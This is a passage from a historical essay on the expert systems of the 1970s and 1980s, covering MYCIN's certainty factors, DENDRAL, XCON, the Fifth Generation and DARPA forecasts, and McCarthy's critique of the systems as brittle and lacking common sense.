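# What the Expert Systems Era Teaches about Forecasting the Limits of AI

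## Expert systems and the kinds of limit claimed for them

An expert system is a computer program that applies hand-written knowledge from human specialists to problems in one narrow field, such as identifying the bacteria in a patient's blood or working out which parts a computer order needs. Researchers built the first ones in the late 1960s, and during the 1980s they were the best-known kind of artificial intelligence. In 1985 Allen Newell, the first president of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, wrote that the emergence of expert systems "has transformed the enterprise of AI" (quoted in the panel discussion *AI History*, 2017).

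Between about 1975 and 1990, expert systems prompted two opposite predictions. Some people expected machines to take over much expert work within a few years. Others argued that a computer could never get past a certain level, whatever its programmers did. Enough time has passed to check who was right, about what, and for which reasons, so the period is useful to anyone weighing present arguments about what AI cannot do. Before checking, though, we need to clarify what each prediction was about, because many of the old disagreements depend on what "it" refers to in "it can't do that".

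### From reasoning to knowledge

Much early AI research sought a single reasoning method that would work on any subject once somebody supplied the facts. But a program that searches through possible sequences of actions meets so many that it runs out of time and memory long before it reaches a sensible choice. Researchers also found that a program needs a great deal of background knowledge just to identify the nouns and verbs in a sentence correctly. *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, a 2024 history column in Communications of the ACM, reports that insiders agree the crucial shift of the late 1960s and 1970s was from seeking powerful reasoning mechanisms to finding better ways of representing knowledge. Elaine Rich's 1983 textbook listed "intelligence requires knowledge" among the few firm results of AI's first twenty years.

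Marvin Minsky's students at MIT reduced the number of possible steps their programs had to search by working on tiny artificial worlds, such as a table of toy blocks. Expert systems did so by sticking to one field of real work, where a specialist had already learned which steps were worth taking.

### How the programs worked

An expert system has two main parts. The *knowledge base* holds the facts and rules of the field. The rules are typically *production rules*, if-then statements that specify what the program should conclude or do when their conditions hold. The *inference engine* selects rules and applies them to the case at hand. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, counts the separation of the two as a key feature. It let builders add or correct a rule without changing the inference engine, and reuse the engine in a different field. Edward Feigenbaum's group at Stanford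 removed the medical knowledge from MYCIN, their program for blood infections, and kept the inference engine. The result, Emycin, was a "shell" that other people could fill with rules from other fields.

An inference engine can run its rules in two directions. *Backward chaining* starts from a possible conclusion and looks for rules that would support it, then for the facts those rules need. *Forward chaining* starts from the facts and applies whatever rules fit them.

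MYCIN worked mainly backward, and a small invented example in its style shows how. Suppose the question is whether the organism in a patient's blood is *Bacteroides*, a kind of bacterium that normally lives in the gut. The knowledge base contains three rules, each with a number for how strongly the conclusion follows:

- Laboratory rule: if the organism is rod-shaped, and it is gram-negative (a result from a standard laboratory stain), and it grows only without oxygen, then it is *Bacteroides* (0.6).
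- Entry rule: if the bacteria entered the blood from the gut, then the organism is *Bacteroides* (0.5).
- Surgery rule: if the patient had bowel surgery in the past week, then the bacteria entered the blood from the gut (0.8).

The engine looks for rules that conclude something about *Bacteroides* and tries the laboratory rule first. Nothing in the knowledge base can establish the organism's shape, stain or response to oxygen, so the program prints those three questions and the physician types the answers. If the answers are rod, gram-negative and "only without oxygen", the laboratory rule applies and *Bacteroides* gets 0.6.

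The entry rule depends on whether the bacteria came from the gut. This time another rule can help establish that, so the engine goes back to the surgery rule, and the program prints "Has the patient had bowel surgery in the past week?" The physician types yes. Entry from the gut now has a value of 0.8. Because that condition is less than certain, the entry rule contributes less than its full strength of 0.5 to *Bacteroides*, namely 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

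These numbers are *certainty factors*. On MYCIN's scale they run from −1 (certainly false) through 0 (no evidence either way) to 1 (certainly true). When two rules with values *a* and *b* both favour the same conclusion, the program combines them like this:

CF = a + b(1 − a)

With the numbers above, the total is 0.6 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.6 + 0.16 = 0.76. The laboratory rule falls 0.4 short of certainty, and the entry rule closes four tenths of that gap. Applying the rules in the other order gives the same result, 0.4 + 0.6 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.76. The total never exceeds 1, however many rules agree. The formulas for evidence against a conclusion are slightly different.

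The 0.76 combines strengths that the physicians who helped write MYCIN's rules chose using their own judgement. It is not a 76% probability, because nobody counted how many patients with these findings turned out to have *Bacteroides*, and the formula has no term for how common an organism is to begin with. The formula also treats the two rules as separate pieces of evidence, so if both rested on the same observation, the program would count that observation twice.

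The same three rules show how such a program could go wrong. Suppose the patient has not had surgery but has a stab wound in the abdomen. A physician would immediately see that a punctured bowel can let bacteria into the blood, much as surgery can. The rules do not mention wounds, so the surgery rule does not apply, the entry rule adds nothing, and the program prints 0.6 without indicating that a relevant fact is missing. This is a mild case of brittleness, the usual term for abrupt failure on cases the builders did not foresee.

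Forward chaining suited a different sort of job. R1, a program for configuring computers, began with a customer's order. To simplify, if the order included a disk drive but no cable to connect it, a rule with those conditions would add the cable. The cable was then a new fact that might satisfy the conditions of another rule, and the process continued until no more rules applied. Forward chaining makes sense when all the data are available at the start and the number of possible answers is enormous. Backward chaining makes more sense when the number of possible answers is manageable and someone has to answer a question to supply each fact.

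Filling the knowledge base was a separate job, done by people called *knowledge engineers*. They interviewed a specialist, wrote candidate rules, and ran the rules on test cases. When the program got a case wrong, they followed the chain of rules back to the error and asked the specialist what to change. A person could therefore find and read an error, which is much harder in a neural network, where knowledge is stored in a great many numerical weights. The drawback was that every piece of knowledge had to pass through an interview.

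### The programs and their period

Several systems come up often in the forecasts of the time. DENDRAL, which Feigenbaum's group developed with the Nobel laureate Joshua Lederberg, inferred the structure of chemical compounds from their formulae and mass spectrometer readings. MYCIN, from the 1970s, identified the bacteria behind serious infections and recommended antibiotics. In a test published in 1979, outside judges rated its choices at least as highly as those of Stanford's own specialists. INTERNIST-1, at the University of Pittsburgh, covered several hundred diseases across internal medicine. It stored its knowledge as disease profiles, with scores linking each disease to its symptoms and test results, so it counts as an expert system even though it did not chain if-then rules as MYCIN did. PROSPECTOR, from the research institute SRI in California, assessed whether a site was likely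 to hold valuable minerals.

The fifth, R1, did the most for the commercial reputation of expert systems. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University designed it for the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), which called it XCON. It turned customers' requirements for DEC's VAX computers into configurations the factory could build. The first release had 480 rules. DEC reported that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. The figure is the company's own, but it comes from daily use in a business, and few other AI programs of the period had comparable results.

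Interest in AI reached its twentieth-century peak in the 1980s, according to a 2024 column in Communications of the ACM, and expert systems drove that rise. In 1983 DARPA, the US military's research agency, began its Strategic Computing Initiative, at a time when Japan's Fifth Generation computing project had alarmed Western governments. By 1985, according to estimates Senator cites, investment had reached about $1 billion a year. The decline began in the late 1980s and led to an AI winter, a period in which funding for AI and interest in it fall sharply. Senator has this winter ending in the mid-1990s, while the column describes a slump of two decades. They may differ partly because the column uses how often English texts mention AI, a frequency that was still falling in 2010, while Senator follows research topics and funding. They also disagree about the 1970s, which Senator counts as an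 earlier winter and the column describes as a time of steady growth.

### What a ceiling claim covers

A *ceiling claim* is a claim that a system, a method or any machine cannot get past some level of ability. Its *scope* is what it covers, which may be one program, one method, all programs of a broad kind, or any machine. People who make such claims often leave the scope unstated, even though it can determine whether the claim is true. An invented example is "It cannot recognise a disease that nobody has written a rule for", which may be true or false depending on what "it" stands for.

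1. *This program.* If "it" is one particular expert system for diagnosis, the sentence is true, and anyone who reads through the knowledge base can confirm it.
2. *This method.* If "it" means any program that works only from hand-written rules, the sentence is still true, or very nearly. A rule about a whole family of diseases might stretch to a member its writer had never heard of, but somebody must have written down something that applies.
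3. *All symbolic programs.* Symbolic AI is AI built from explicit symbols and rules, and a person need not be the one who writes the rules. The sentence is now false. Around 1980 Ryszard Michalski and Richard Chilausky, at the University of Illinois, had a program derive its own rules for telling soybean diseases apart from descriptions of diseased plants.
4. *Any machine.* False again. The soybean program is enough to settle it, and a neural network that learns from labelled medical images has no written rules for any disease.

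Someone who watched an expert system fail on an unfamiliar disease in 1980 could have been right to say that the program could not diagnose it, but wrong to say that no machine could. A program's failure establishes a limit only for that program. Extending the claim to the method requires some further reason to think that other programs of the same type would fail in the same way, and extending it to every possible machine requires much more. A success, by contrast, refutes every claim wide enough to cover it, but not the narrower ones. If a neural network does what someone said no machine could do, the claim about all machines is false, but the success does not settle whether a symbolic program could do it.

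Even a proven limit could be applied too broadly. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that a perceptron, a simple neural network with a single layer of adjustable connections, cannot compute "exclusive or", the function that gives yes when exactly one of two inputs is yes. The result is correct, but a network with one more layer can compute the function. As Senator recounts, researchers largely abandoned the approach after the 1969 result. Fourteen years later Rich dismissed learning programs that start from a random network in two sentences of a textbook, in a passage that Communications of the ACM reprints. Rich wrote that of the many attempts, "none of them have met with any degree of success", so the book would not discuss them further. This was a report on past attempts and not a claim about what the method could ever achieve, but dropping the method for that reason treated it as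 having a limit. Descendants of those networks brought AI back to prominence in the 2010s.

### How to score a forecast

Scoring a forecast fairly requires knowing what the person said, its subject and scope, when it was supposed to happen by, why the person believed it, and what actually happened. Where the wording is loose, the fair reading is the one that fits the author's own examples, even if a less plausible reading would be easier to refute. The verdict can then be true, false, still open, or too vague to score, and it may well differ between the forecast's substance and its date.

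The time frame of a ceiling claim needs particular care, because "cannot" may mean "cannot at present", "will not within ten years" or "never will". The first describes the present, and the second can be checked after ten years. One counterexample refutes a claim of "never", but no amount of waiting can confirm it, so at best it has held so far. Predictions that something will happen "one day" can be confirmed but not refuted.

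The grounds for a claim matter because people can be right by luck, and anyone learning from the record needs to know which kinds of evidence deserved trust. A demonstration is weak evidence. Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, a 1971 MIT program that discussed a table of toy blocks in typed English, impressed almost everyone who read its published dialogue, but Winograd later said that the dialogue had followed a careful script and that the program never worked reliably even on blocks. A test on cases the builders had not seen is better evidence, and years of routine use, as with XCON, are better still, at least for that task. Some claims about limits have no such evidence and rest instead on arguments from principle about what computation or rules can ever do. The question then is whether the argument, if sound, would support the whole claim.

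Finally, forecasts of ability differ from forecasts of sales, adoption or funding, because a program may do a task well and still have few buyers. Senator gives the example of medical diagnosis, where success did little for doctors because diagnosis is a small part of their work. XCON did its job, yet by 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems and their rules, which few other companies could have afforded. Someone who predicted in 1980 that programs would configure computers was right, even though a prediction that most large firms would soon run on such programs would have been wrong. But poor sales are also evidence about the method if firms gave up on expert systems because every change in their business meant rewriting rules by hand. Each case has to be examined to see how much of the cost came from the programs themselves.

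## Forecasts that expert systems would transform work, and what happened

### The evidence from DENDRAL and XCON

DENDRAL, the Stanford program that inferred chemical structures, gave people a good reason to expect a lot from expert systems. The same atoms can join up in a great many ways, and a chemist with an unknown sample has to find the one arrangement that is actually in the tube. Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum (1987), in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, gave the figures for a molecule with 20 carbon atoms, 43 hydrogen atoms and one nitrogen atom (C20H43N). The number of structures left to consider fell each time the program's builders added a source of chemical information:

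| Information added | Structures remaining |
|---|---|
| Topology (what can exist in three-dimensional space) | 42,867,912 |
| Valence (how many bonds each atom can form) | 14,715,814 |
| Rules of thumb for reading the mass spectrum | 1,284,792 |
| First principles of chemistry | 1,074,648 |
| Rules for reading nuclear magnetic resonance data | 1 |

Valence rules out about two thirds of the arrangements. A mass spectrometer breaks molecules up and weighs the pieces, and rules about which bonds tend to break cut the remainder by a factor of eleven. General chemistry removes another sixth. Nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) data, which include the number of methyl groups (carbons with three hydrogens), reduce the number of arrangements from over a million to one.

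Lenat and Feigenbaum took this as a lesson about where a program's power comes from. By 1995, someone could perhaps speed up a blind search by a factor of 43 million by building a computer with 43 million processors. But as early as 1965, someone could ask chemists how they avoided the search and write down the answer.

I think the lesson is mostly right, but the last row of the table overstates it, because the drop from a million to one took a second instrument as well as rules for reading its output. The DENDRAL team had acknowledged this years earlier. *On Generality and Problem Solving*, by Feigenbaum, Buchanan and Lederberg, lists what appears to be the same molecule among several dozen amines (compounds built around a nitrogen atom) and remarks that the mass spectrum alone did little to help either human experts or the program find the answer. Adding NMR data narrowed most of the amines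 to a single structure, and the worst cases to 24, in about half a second each. The specialised rules also mattered a great deal. The team estimated that the program's most general methods could take up to thirty thousand times as long on the same problems.

Feigenbaum and colleagues also reported that DENDRAL was an expert on some families of molecules, even compared with the best chemists, but that for the others, "i.e., most of chemistry, it performs as a novice, or worse". Methods that had worked on ketones and ethers proved grossly inadequate for amines, so the team had to develop new ones.

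The evidence from XCON was financial. DEC had already tried and failed to write a conventional program to configure its VAX computers, according to *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a Middlesex University teaching page. In December 1978 DEC still doubted the AI alternative too much to pay for it, so McDermott first had to offer a small prototype. By 1986 XCON had processed 80,000 orders with 95–98% accuracy.

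Estimates of XCON's savings differ. Middlesex University gives $25 million a year. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook gives $40 million by 1986, as quoted in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, Luke Muehlhauser's 2016 study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. DEC's own figure also covers a related system, which may explain part of the gap. Lecture notes from the University of Auckland describe the saving as the cost of mistakes avoided. They include recollections of other manufacturers' computer installations that waited weeks because nobody had ordered certain cables. The notes add that XCON cost DEC many millions of dollars, and it is unclear whether anyone subtracted this from the savings.

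Even the lower figure is impressive, but XCON was unusual. Russell and Norvig report that the chemical company DuPont had 100 expert systems in use by about 1988, saving an estimated $10 million a year. That averages $100,000 per system, a decent return on a small program but only about one four-hundredth of what DEC reported for XCON. *What makes expert systems survive over 10 years* (Nurminen, Karonen and Hätönen, 2002), in a review of earlier research, notes that most of the DuPont systems in a later study were very small and had each been developed by one person. XCON was therefore a poor guide to what a company would gain from a typical expert system.

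### From one field to all of them

DENDRAL and XCON justified a forecast that programs would match specialists at some narrow, well-defined jobs. Many people went further. At a business workshop in May 1983, Frederick Hayes-Roth of Teknowledge, a company that Stanford researchers had founded to sell the technology, said that expert systems equalled or exceeded human experts at complex tasks. *Knowledge Science and Technology* (Gaines, 2000) quotes this as the received wisdom of the time. Lenat and Feigenbaum held that many useful jobs were narrow enough for a program to become competent with only 50 to 1,000 rules. Most commercial systems were about that size, judging by an industry participant's recollections in Software Memories' *AI memories*. If a few hundred rules were enough for each job, companies could build programs for the professions one job at a time.

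By 1987 a version of this forecast was ordinary business advice. That year, the Butler Cox Foundation's *Expert Systems in Business*, a report by a British consultancy for its corporate members, said that computers had so far automated clerical work and would increasingly automate professional and technical work. The forecast is too vague to score because it gives no date and no amount beyond "increasingly".

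The weak point in these forecasts is the assumption that other jobs resemble the ones expert systems had already done. DENDRAL's builders were later cautious about this. Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues (1993), in *DENDRAL*, emphasised that the project had taken on a relatively narrow problem with a clear measure of success. They also wrote that its success, at a time when more general systems were failing, did not decide which approach was better. A chemist can eventually find out whether an answer was right, and a configured computer can be checked for missing cables. Much professional work has no such check, which makes it hard to tell whether a new rule has made the program better or worse.

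### Japan's Fifth Generation

In 1981 Japan announced a ten-year plan to build a "fifth generation" of computers, designed to draw conclusions from stored knowledge and communicate with people in ordinary language. The planners, led by Tohru Moto-oka of the University of Tokyo, set unusually definite targets. The hardware was to perform between 100 million and a billion logical inferences a second, an inference being roughly one application of one rule. Existing machines performed between 10,000 and 100,000. A translation program was to have a vocabulary of 100,000 words and handle 90% of a text correctly, leaving the rest to a human translator. A dictation machine was to have a vocabulary of 10,000 words.

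Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck brought the plan to a wide American audience in *The Fifth Generation* (1983). They argued that the wealth of nations would come to depend more on knowledge than on land, labour or capital, and that reasoning machines would be central to producing that knowledge. They warned that the United States risked losing the whole industry to Japan, which they thought could capture the market even if it met only some of its targets, provided the engineering was good enough.

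The project ended in 1992, after spending more than $400 million. Its parallel computers met the minimum speed target by passing 100 million inferences a second. But by then ordinary processors had become so much faster and cheaper that few people wanted a special inference machine. The government offered the project's software free to anyone. The planned translator and dictation machine never appeared, and Japan did not capture the market.

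Both abilities were later developed elsewhere. Gaines notes that by 2000 speech recognition was a routine office product from companies such as IBM, and that a free website could translate Wittgenstein's remark about what one cannot speak of as "about which one cannot speak, over it one must be silent", which is clumsy but understandable. In Gaines's view, neither development owed much to AI research. The planners were therefore right that computers would translate and take dictation, but they were wrong about the method and some years off on the date.

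The planners had moved from expert work to everyday abilities. Knowledge of which bonds break in a mass spectrometer is rare, but a few chemists can put it into words, whereas hardly anyone has written down the knowledge that every speaker uses to follow a conversation. The plan's emphasis on speed was also odd, because Feigenbaum had learned from DENDRAL that a faster computer is a poor substitute for knowledge. Speed was the target the project met, and meeting it changed very little.

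Feigenbaum and McCorduck knew that this sort of reasoning could go wrong. In a passage that Muehlhauser quotes, they describe researchers of the 1950s and 1960s who thought that finding the essence of great chess playing would mean finding the core of human intelligence. They wrote that those researchers should have paid attention to all the brilliant chess players who are otherwise unexceptional. A similar doubt applies to a program that excels at chemistry.

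### DARPA's Strategic Computing plan

DARPA published its own plan in October 1983 and proposed to spend $600 million over the first five years. To keep the research tied to visible results, the plan included an application for each of three services: a self-driving vehicle for the army, an assistant for air force pilots, and a battle management system for the navy. *Strategic Computing* (2002), a history by Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, puts the extra spending over the following decade at about $1 billion.

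DARPA wanted the vehicle to plan a route from a digital map, drive it across open country and steer around obstacles. Its planners saw this partly as a job for a very large, fast expert system. They estimated that the system would need about 6,500 rules and have to perform 7,000 rule applications a second, when existing systems had about 2,000 rules and performed at most 100 applications a second. In 1987 the test vehicle crossed about 600 metres of rough ground by itself, at about 3 kilometres an hour. It went faster on roads, but shadows and changes in the light could disrupt its vision system, and DARPA soon gave up the demonstrations.

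In 2004 DARPA held a race for driverless vehicles in the Mojave Desert, and none got further than 12 kilometres. The next year five vehicles finished a 212-kilometre course. The winner, Stanford's Stanley, learned from its own sensor data what drivable ground looked like. The 1983 forecast was right that a machine could do this, but it was too early by well over a decade and wrong that hand-written rules would be the way to do it.

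The pilot's assistant was meant to track the aircraft and the threats around it, and advise the pilot by voice. Contractors had versions working in flight simulators by the early 1990s, but the assistant did not go into service in combat aircraft. The navy's system was supposed to predict events at sea, suggest courses of action and explain its suggestions. One part of it, an expert system called FRESH at Pacific Fleet headquarters, came closest to ordinary use. FRESH monitored the readiness of ships and proposed replacements when one became unavailable. Its job resembled XCON's, with a long list of known items and constraints. The parts meant to work out what an enemy might do made much less progress.

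Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon, observed in *Mind Children* (1988) that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. Moravec argued that evolution has refined sight and movement in animals over hundreds of millions of years, and that people now do these things without noticing how much work is involved. In his view, abstract reasoning is recent and seems difficult because we are not very good at it.

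Expert systems also relied on a person or an instrument to turn the world into symbols before the program began. XCON started from an order that named the parts, and DENDRAL started from a formula and a list of measurements. The vehicle had to work out for itself from a camera image that there was a ditch on the left. A knowledge engineer could not get the rules for that by interviewing a driver, because drivers do not know how they see a ditch.

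Moravec's observation is about the computers of 1988. It gives no reason to think perception would stay out of reach, and Moravec did not think it would.

### Market forecasts

The market forecasts are, in principle, the easiest to check. Gaines reprints a 1985 projection for the AI industry, evidently in millions of dollars, in which sales of expert systems grow from 4 in 1981 to 74 in 1985 and 810 in 1990. The total for all AI products and government contracts rises from 719 in 1985 to 4,245 in 1990. The forecast for expert systems was fairly reasonable given the earlier figures, because sales had roughly doubled every year from 1981 to 1985 and the forecast had growth slowing to about 60% a year after that.

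The forecast was still far too high. Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, reports that a predicted market of $4 billion turned out to be an order of magnitude smaller, which would mean a few hundred million dollars. Russell and Norvig write that the AI industry reached "billions of dollars in 1988", but they count robots, vision systems and specialised hardware as well as expert systems, so the two figures may describe different things. The 1985 projection also gives $2.4 billion for 1988, however, and I suspect that some histories of the boom repeat a forecast as if it were a result.

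Part of the shortfall came from changes in the computer market and had little to do with what expert systems could do. Computers for AI work were the largest item in the projection for 1990, at 1,570 of the 4,245. During the 1980s several companies sold expensive workstations designed to run Lisp, the programming language of most AI research. General-purpose workstations then caught up, and as Senator recounts, the specialised makers could not compete with companies that had far more customers. The trade newsletter *Expert Systems Strategies*, in its review of 1989, described hard times for the makers of Lisp machines and for most sellers of expert system tools. Conventional manufacturers such as IBM, DEC and Sun were doing reasonably well and saw expert systems as one of the more promising ways to sell hardware in the 1990s.

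The toolmakers' troubles are more informative about the method. They sold shells that contained no industry knowledge, but according to Senator, customers wanted systems that already had it, because acquiring that knowledge was the main cost. Hayes-Roth had expected Teknowledge to sell $3 million to $6 million in 1983. Gaines reports that by 2000 its revenue had grown to $12 million a year, which barely kept pace with inflation.

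Sales figures for AI also leave out some use of rule-based techniques. The British AI pioneer Donald Michie noted that people stop calling a technique AI once they understand how it works, which Gaines calls the Michie effect. Rule-based processing moved into database software and into the "business rules" that companies use to automate their procedures, and nobody counted those sales as AI sales. A forecast of companies' use of if-then rules would have been more accurate than a forecast of their spending on AI.

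Some professional forecasters were much more careful. The Butler Cox Foundation's *Expert Systems* (1983) predicted that there would be no revolution in data processing for five years. Four years later, the Butler Cox Foundation (1987) judged this prediction correct, which was slightly early but reasonable. The market research firm INPUT (1985) cited Ada Lovelace's nineteenth-century remark that people tend first to overrate a new development and then to undervalue it. INPUT was certain that expert systems would go through the same cycle, and they did. It also admitted that it could not tell where in the cycle 1985 was, although investors needed to know this most.

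### What became of the systems companies built

Gill provides the best evidence on how the early commercial systems fared. Starting from a catalogue of commercial applications compiled in 1987, Gill tracked down an important group of them by telephone and gathered detailed information on each. Between 1987 and 1992, most of these systems fell into disuse or were abandoned, while about a third continued to thrive.

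It is hard to know how bad that survival rate is. Nurminen and colleagues describe Gill's sample as systems whose owners had first reported them as successes, so the rate for all the systems that companies started was probably lower. D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins, in a survey for the British government's Alvey programme, similarly found many project teams but few systems in operation, and those were mostly simple. But five years is a fair age for business software, and a third may not be so low compared with conventional programs of the same period. Without that comparison, the figure shows that most early systems did not last, but not that expert systems were unusually short-lived.

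Gill concluded that the systems had mostly failed because users did not accept them, the developers left, the change from development to maintenance went badly, or the company's priorities shifted, rather than because of technical performance or economics. On this account, the optimists were right that the programs could do the work but wrong about what would happen to them inside a company.

I am hesitant to accept the division between technical and managerial causes. If a system falls out of use because the person who understood its rules has taken another job, that is a failure of management, but it also happens because programs made of hand-written rules need somebody to keep them up to date.

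The eight systems that Nurminen and colleagues helped to build at Nokia between 1986 and 1990 include some of each. Nokia used DXCON to configure telephone exchanges for several hundred deliveries and stopped when its fixed-exchange business declined, which was a real change of priorities. RFT, a tool for designing radio circuits, was meant to collect design rules from experienced engineers and pass them on to beginners. A prototype was fairly easy to build, but keeping the rules up to date became a problem, and designers change their goals as they work. When Nurminen and colleagues wrote, only RFT's graphical interface was still in use. Similarly, users of a project planning program could have the computer schedule their tasks but mostly preferred to move them around by hand.

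In these cases, forecasters wrongly assumed that a working demonstration would lead to a product that people would use and maintain for years. A product has to keep working after its builder has left and the job has changed, which a demonstration with the builder in the room doesn't test.

But many expert systems were put to work. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found published records of 440 in use, some of which cut the time for a task from days to minutes or seconds. The count cannot show how many lasted, because articles seldom reported that a company had later stopped using its system. It does show that companies found useful applications in most areas of business.

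One expert system that lasted was at the drug company Eli Lilly, where an employee called Phil checked the data from the fermentation plant. As Gaines tells it, Phil was satisfied within a few weeks that the system reliably reached the same conclusions he did, and it took over that part of his job, saving him 40 hours a month. When the system detected a problem, or its conclusion was uncertain, it paged Phil or an assistant. Colleagues called it "Phil in a box", and Phil took early retirement in 1993. This is very close to what the optimists had promised, including the preservation of an expert's knowledge after the expert has gone, though the system did only about a quarter of one person's job in one plant.

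By the late 1980s, according to Russell and Norvig, nearly every major American corporation was using expert systems or looking into them. A forecast in 1983 that companies would find these systems worth building would therefore have been right, but a forecast that the systems would take over much of professional work within a decade or so would have been wrong.

### How much of the excitement was about human-level AI

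Muehlhauser reviewed histories of AI and many of the original forecasts, and concluded that researchers in the 1980s mostly did not promise human-level machines. The excitement early in that decade was mainly about narrow systems that could make money. This contradicts part of a common story in which researchers promised human-level machines in the 1950s and 1960s, failed, made the same promise in the 1980s, and failed again. People tell that story as a reason to discount whatever AI researchers say now. Muehlhauser calls the evidence mixed.

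Daniel Crevier, who wrote a history of AI in 1993, remembered reading in the early 1980s that broad artificial intelligence might be many years away, but that programs that captured an expert's decisions in a narrow field seemed close. By 1984, senior researchers were publicly warning one another about inflated expectations.

Articles in the business press were more cautious than their headlines. A 1982 article in *Fortune* opened by asking whether researchers were on the threshold of a breakthrough to genuine machine intelligence. Muehlhauser reads this as a hook, because the rest of the article is about how hard it was to get even simple programs to work, and it ends with a warning about exaggeration. Two years later the same author wrote in *Fortune* that the applications where expert systems were likely to improve on human experts were "very specialized and very few". The author also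 described a system that would gather information from many sources, analyse it and offer conclusions, but called it a "promised fantasy" and said such things were almost certainly "years and years away". The forecast of timing was correct, but "fantasy" was too strong, since language models now do much of this.

Muehlhauser also looked at a collection of published forecasts of human-level AI and found only three from 1971 to 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI researcher David Waltz. Both men estimated the computing power of the human brain and extended the trend in computer hardware until it matched that level, and none of the three forecasts had much to do with expert systems.

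This last piece of evidence is weaker than it looks. The collection has only 65 forecasts, and Muehlhauser warns that it may be heavily biased towards forecasts that were easy to find. Three is a small number, but nobody knows how many existed. The two sorts of excitement were also not always distinct. The Japanese and American governments both presented their projects as steps towards intelligent machines, and conversation and vision are not narrow skills. Even so, neither plan promised a machine that could do everything a person can, and the companies buying expert systems were not paying for one.

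Several well-known researchers predicted human-level machines within a generation, but others did not. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% thought it would take longer than 50 years.

So the forecast of human-level AI failed once, not twice as the common story has it, and it was less unanimous than people remember. The 1980s add little to the case against such forecasts, because few people were making them then. The decade is much better evidence about forecasts made by people who see a program do one expert's job well and conclude that it will soon do many others, or that companies will soon depend on it.

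## Why expert systems failed outside their fields

An expert system's competence in one field usually did not extend to cases just beyond it, although people who saw XCON configure computers and expected similar programs to take over other expert work had assumed it would. John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who named artificial intelligence, attributed this to a lack of common sense. In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984), he called expert systems "brittle", meaning that they were difficult to extend beyond the scope their designers had planned and usually did not recognise their own limitations.

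These complaints differ because a programmer who tries to add to the program finds it hard to extend, while a user who gets a bad answer has no reason to doubt it. Several separate faults caused the two complaints, and adding rules could fix some of these faults but made others worse.

### Concepts the rules could not express

McCarthy gave the example of a physician telling MYCIN that a patient has *Vibrio cholerae*, the bacterium that causes cholera, in the intestines. MYCIN would recommend two weeks of tetracycline, an antibiotic, and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but cholera kills through fluid loss, and the patient would most likely die long before the two weeks were up.

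MYCIN made this error because its rules covered bacteria, symptoms, laboratory tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not doctors, hospitals, illness or death. Given the name of a bacterium, the program could find a drug that works against it. To find anything wrong with the plan, it also needed to represent that the patient is losing fluid, that the loss continues while the antibiotic works, and that people who lose enough fluid die in less than two weeks, but it had no terms for any of this. It matched treatments to the physician's answers without predicting what a treatment would do. The physicians who helped write the rules had thought about the effects of each drug, but the rules kept only their conclusions.

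One of the missing pieces was a problem for the whole field. McCarthy explained that AI programs of the time represented an event by the new situation it produced. This is adequate when one event follows another. But in the cholera case, the drug kills bacteria while the disease dehydrates the patient, and McCarthy considered representing such overlapping events a major unsolved problem.

MYCIN failed differently when a bacterium was new. Researchers identified *Legionella*, which causes Legionnaires' disease, after MYCIN's builders had finished. If a physician typed the name, the program printed "unrecognized response", which at least showed the physician that something was wrong. MYCIN accepted the name of the cholera bacterium, however, and printed a recommendation that looked like any other.

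The cholera case is a slightly unfair test, because MYCIN's builders had designed it for blood infections and meningitis, and any physician would know to replace the lost fluid. McCarthy acknowledged much of this when answering questions after the lecture, saying that the physician was supposed to supply the common sense and that it was not clear whether MYCIN needed any itself. Some of the specialists McCarthy consulted about selling MYCIN to doctors would have accepted it if someone kept it up to date with new tests and drugs. Others thought it was nowhere near ready for ordinary use, because it did not indicate the limits of its competence.

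### Why the programs answered when they should have declined

If none of an expert system's rules applies to a case, the system reaches no conclusion, and the user can see that. Missing rules are harder to notice when other rules apply, even if the missing ones would have changed the answer. In the earlier example of the patient with a stab wound, the program printed 0.6 for *Bacteroides*, the same number it would have printed for a patient with no wound. That number measures how strongly the applied rules support the conclusion, not how much of the relevant medicine the knowledge base covers.

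Builders could write rules for declining a case, but these rules need conditions too. "If the infection is in the intestines, refer the patient to a specialist" is easy to write once somebody has thought of cholera. But builders cannot write a rule like this to decline every case they did not foresee, because its conditions would have to describe those cases.

People can also notice that a case is unlike any they have seen before. MYCIN could not, because it collected many facts about the current patient but never compared one patient's infection with another's. McCarthy pointed out that this would make it hard to modify MYCIN to learn from experience. It also meant that the hundredth patient could differ from the previous 99 in some alarming way without any effect on the output.

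Many AI programs also used a shortcut called the *closed-world assumption*, which treats anything missing from the database as false. In McCarthy's example, a database of things that can fly lists birds and aeroplanes but not camels, so the program concludes that camels cannot fly, and nobody has to list everything that can't. The assumption is safe when the list is complete. If a computer order lists every part and the cable is not there, the cable is missing. The assumption can fail in medicine, where a finding may be absent from the record because nobody looked for it.

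Even a good general rule, such as "birds can fly", has exceptions, including penguins, ostriches and birds that have lost certain feathers. McCarthy had developed a formal method, *circumscription*, that lets a program assume things are normal until it has a reason not to. Builders could add an exception without rewriting the rule, but they still had to think of the exception.

Some of these failures were avoidable. In *Expert Systems: Perils and Promise*, Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) told knowledge engineers to work out when a system's knowledge stops applying, and observed that systems like MYCIN often left those limits unstated. A list of excluded conditions would have identified cholera as outside the system's scope, but it would not have helped with problems that no one had listed.

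### Facts that could serve only one purpose

McCarthy doubted that production rules could express everyday facts adequately. For example, when two objects collide, they often make a noise. A person can use this fact to make a noise, to avoid making one, or to work out why there wasn't one. It also helps explain why a dog will bark if an intruder steps on gravel. A production rule contains such a fact only as a step in one particular procedure.

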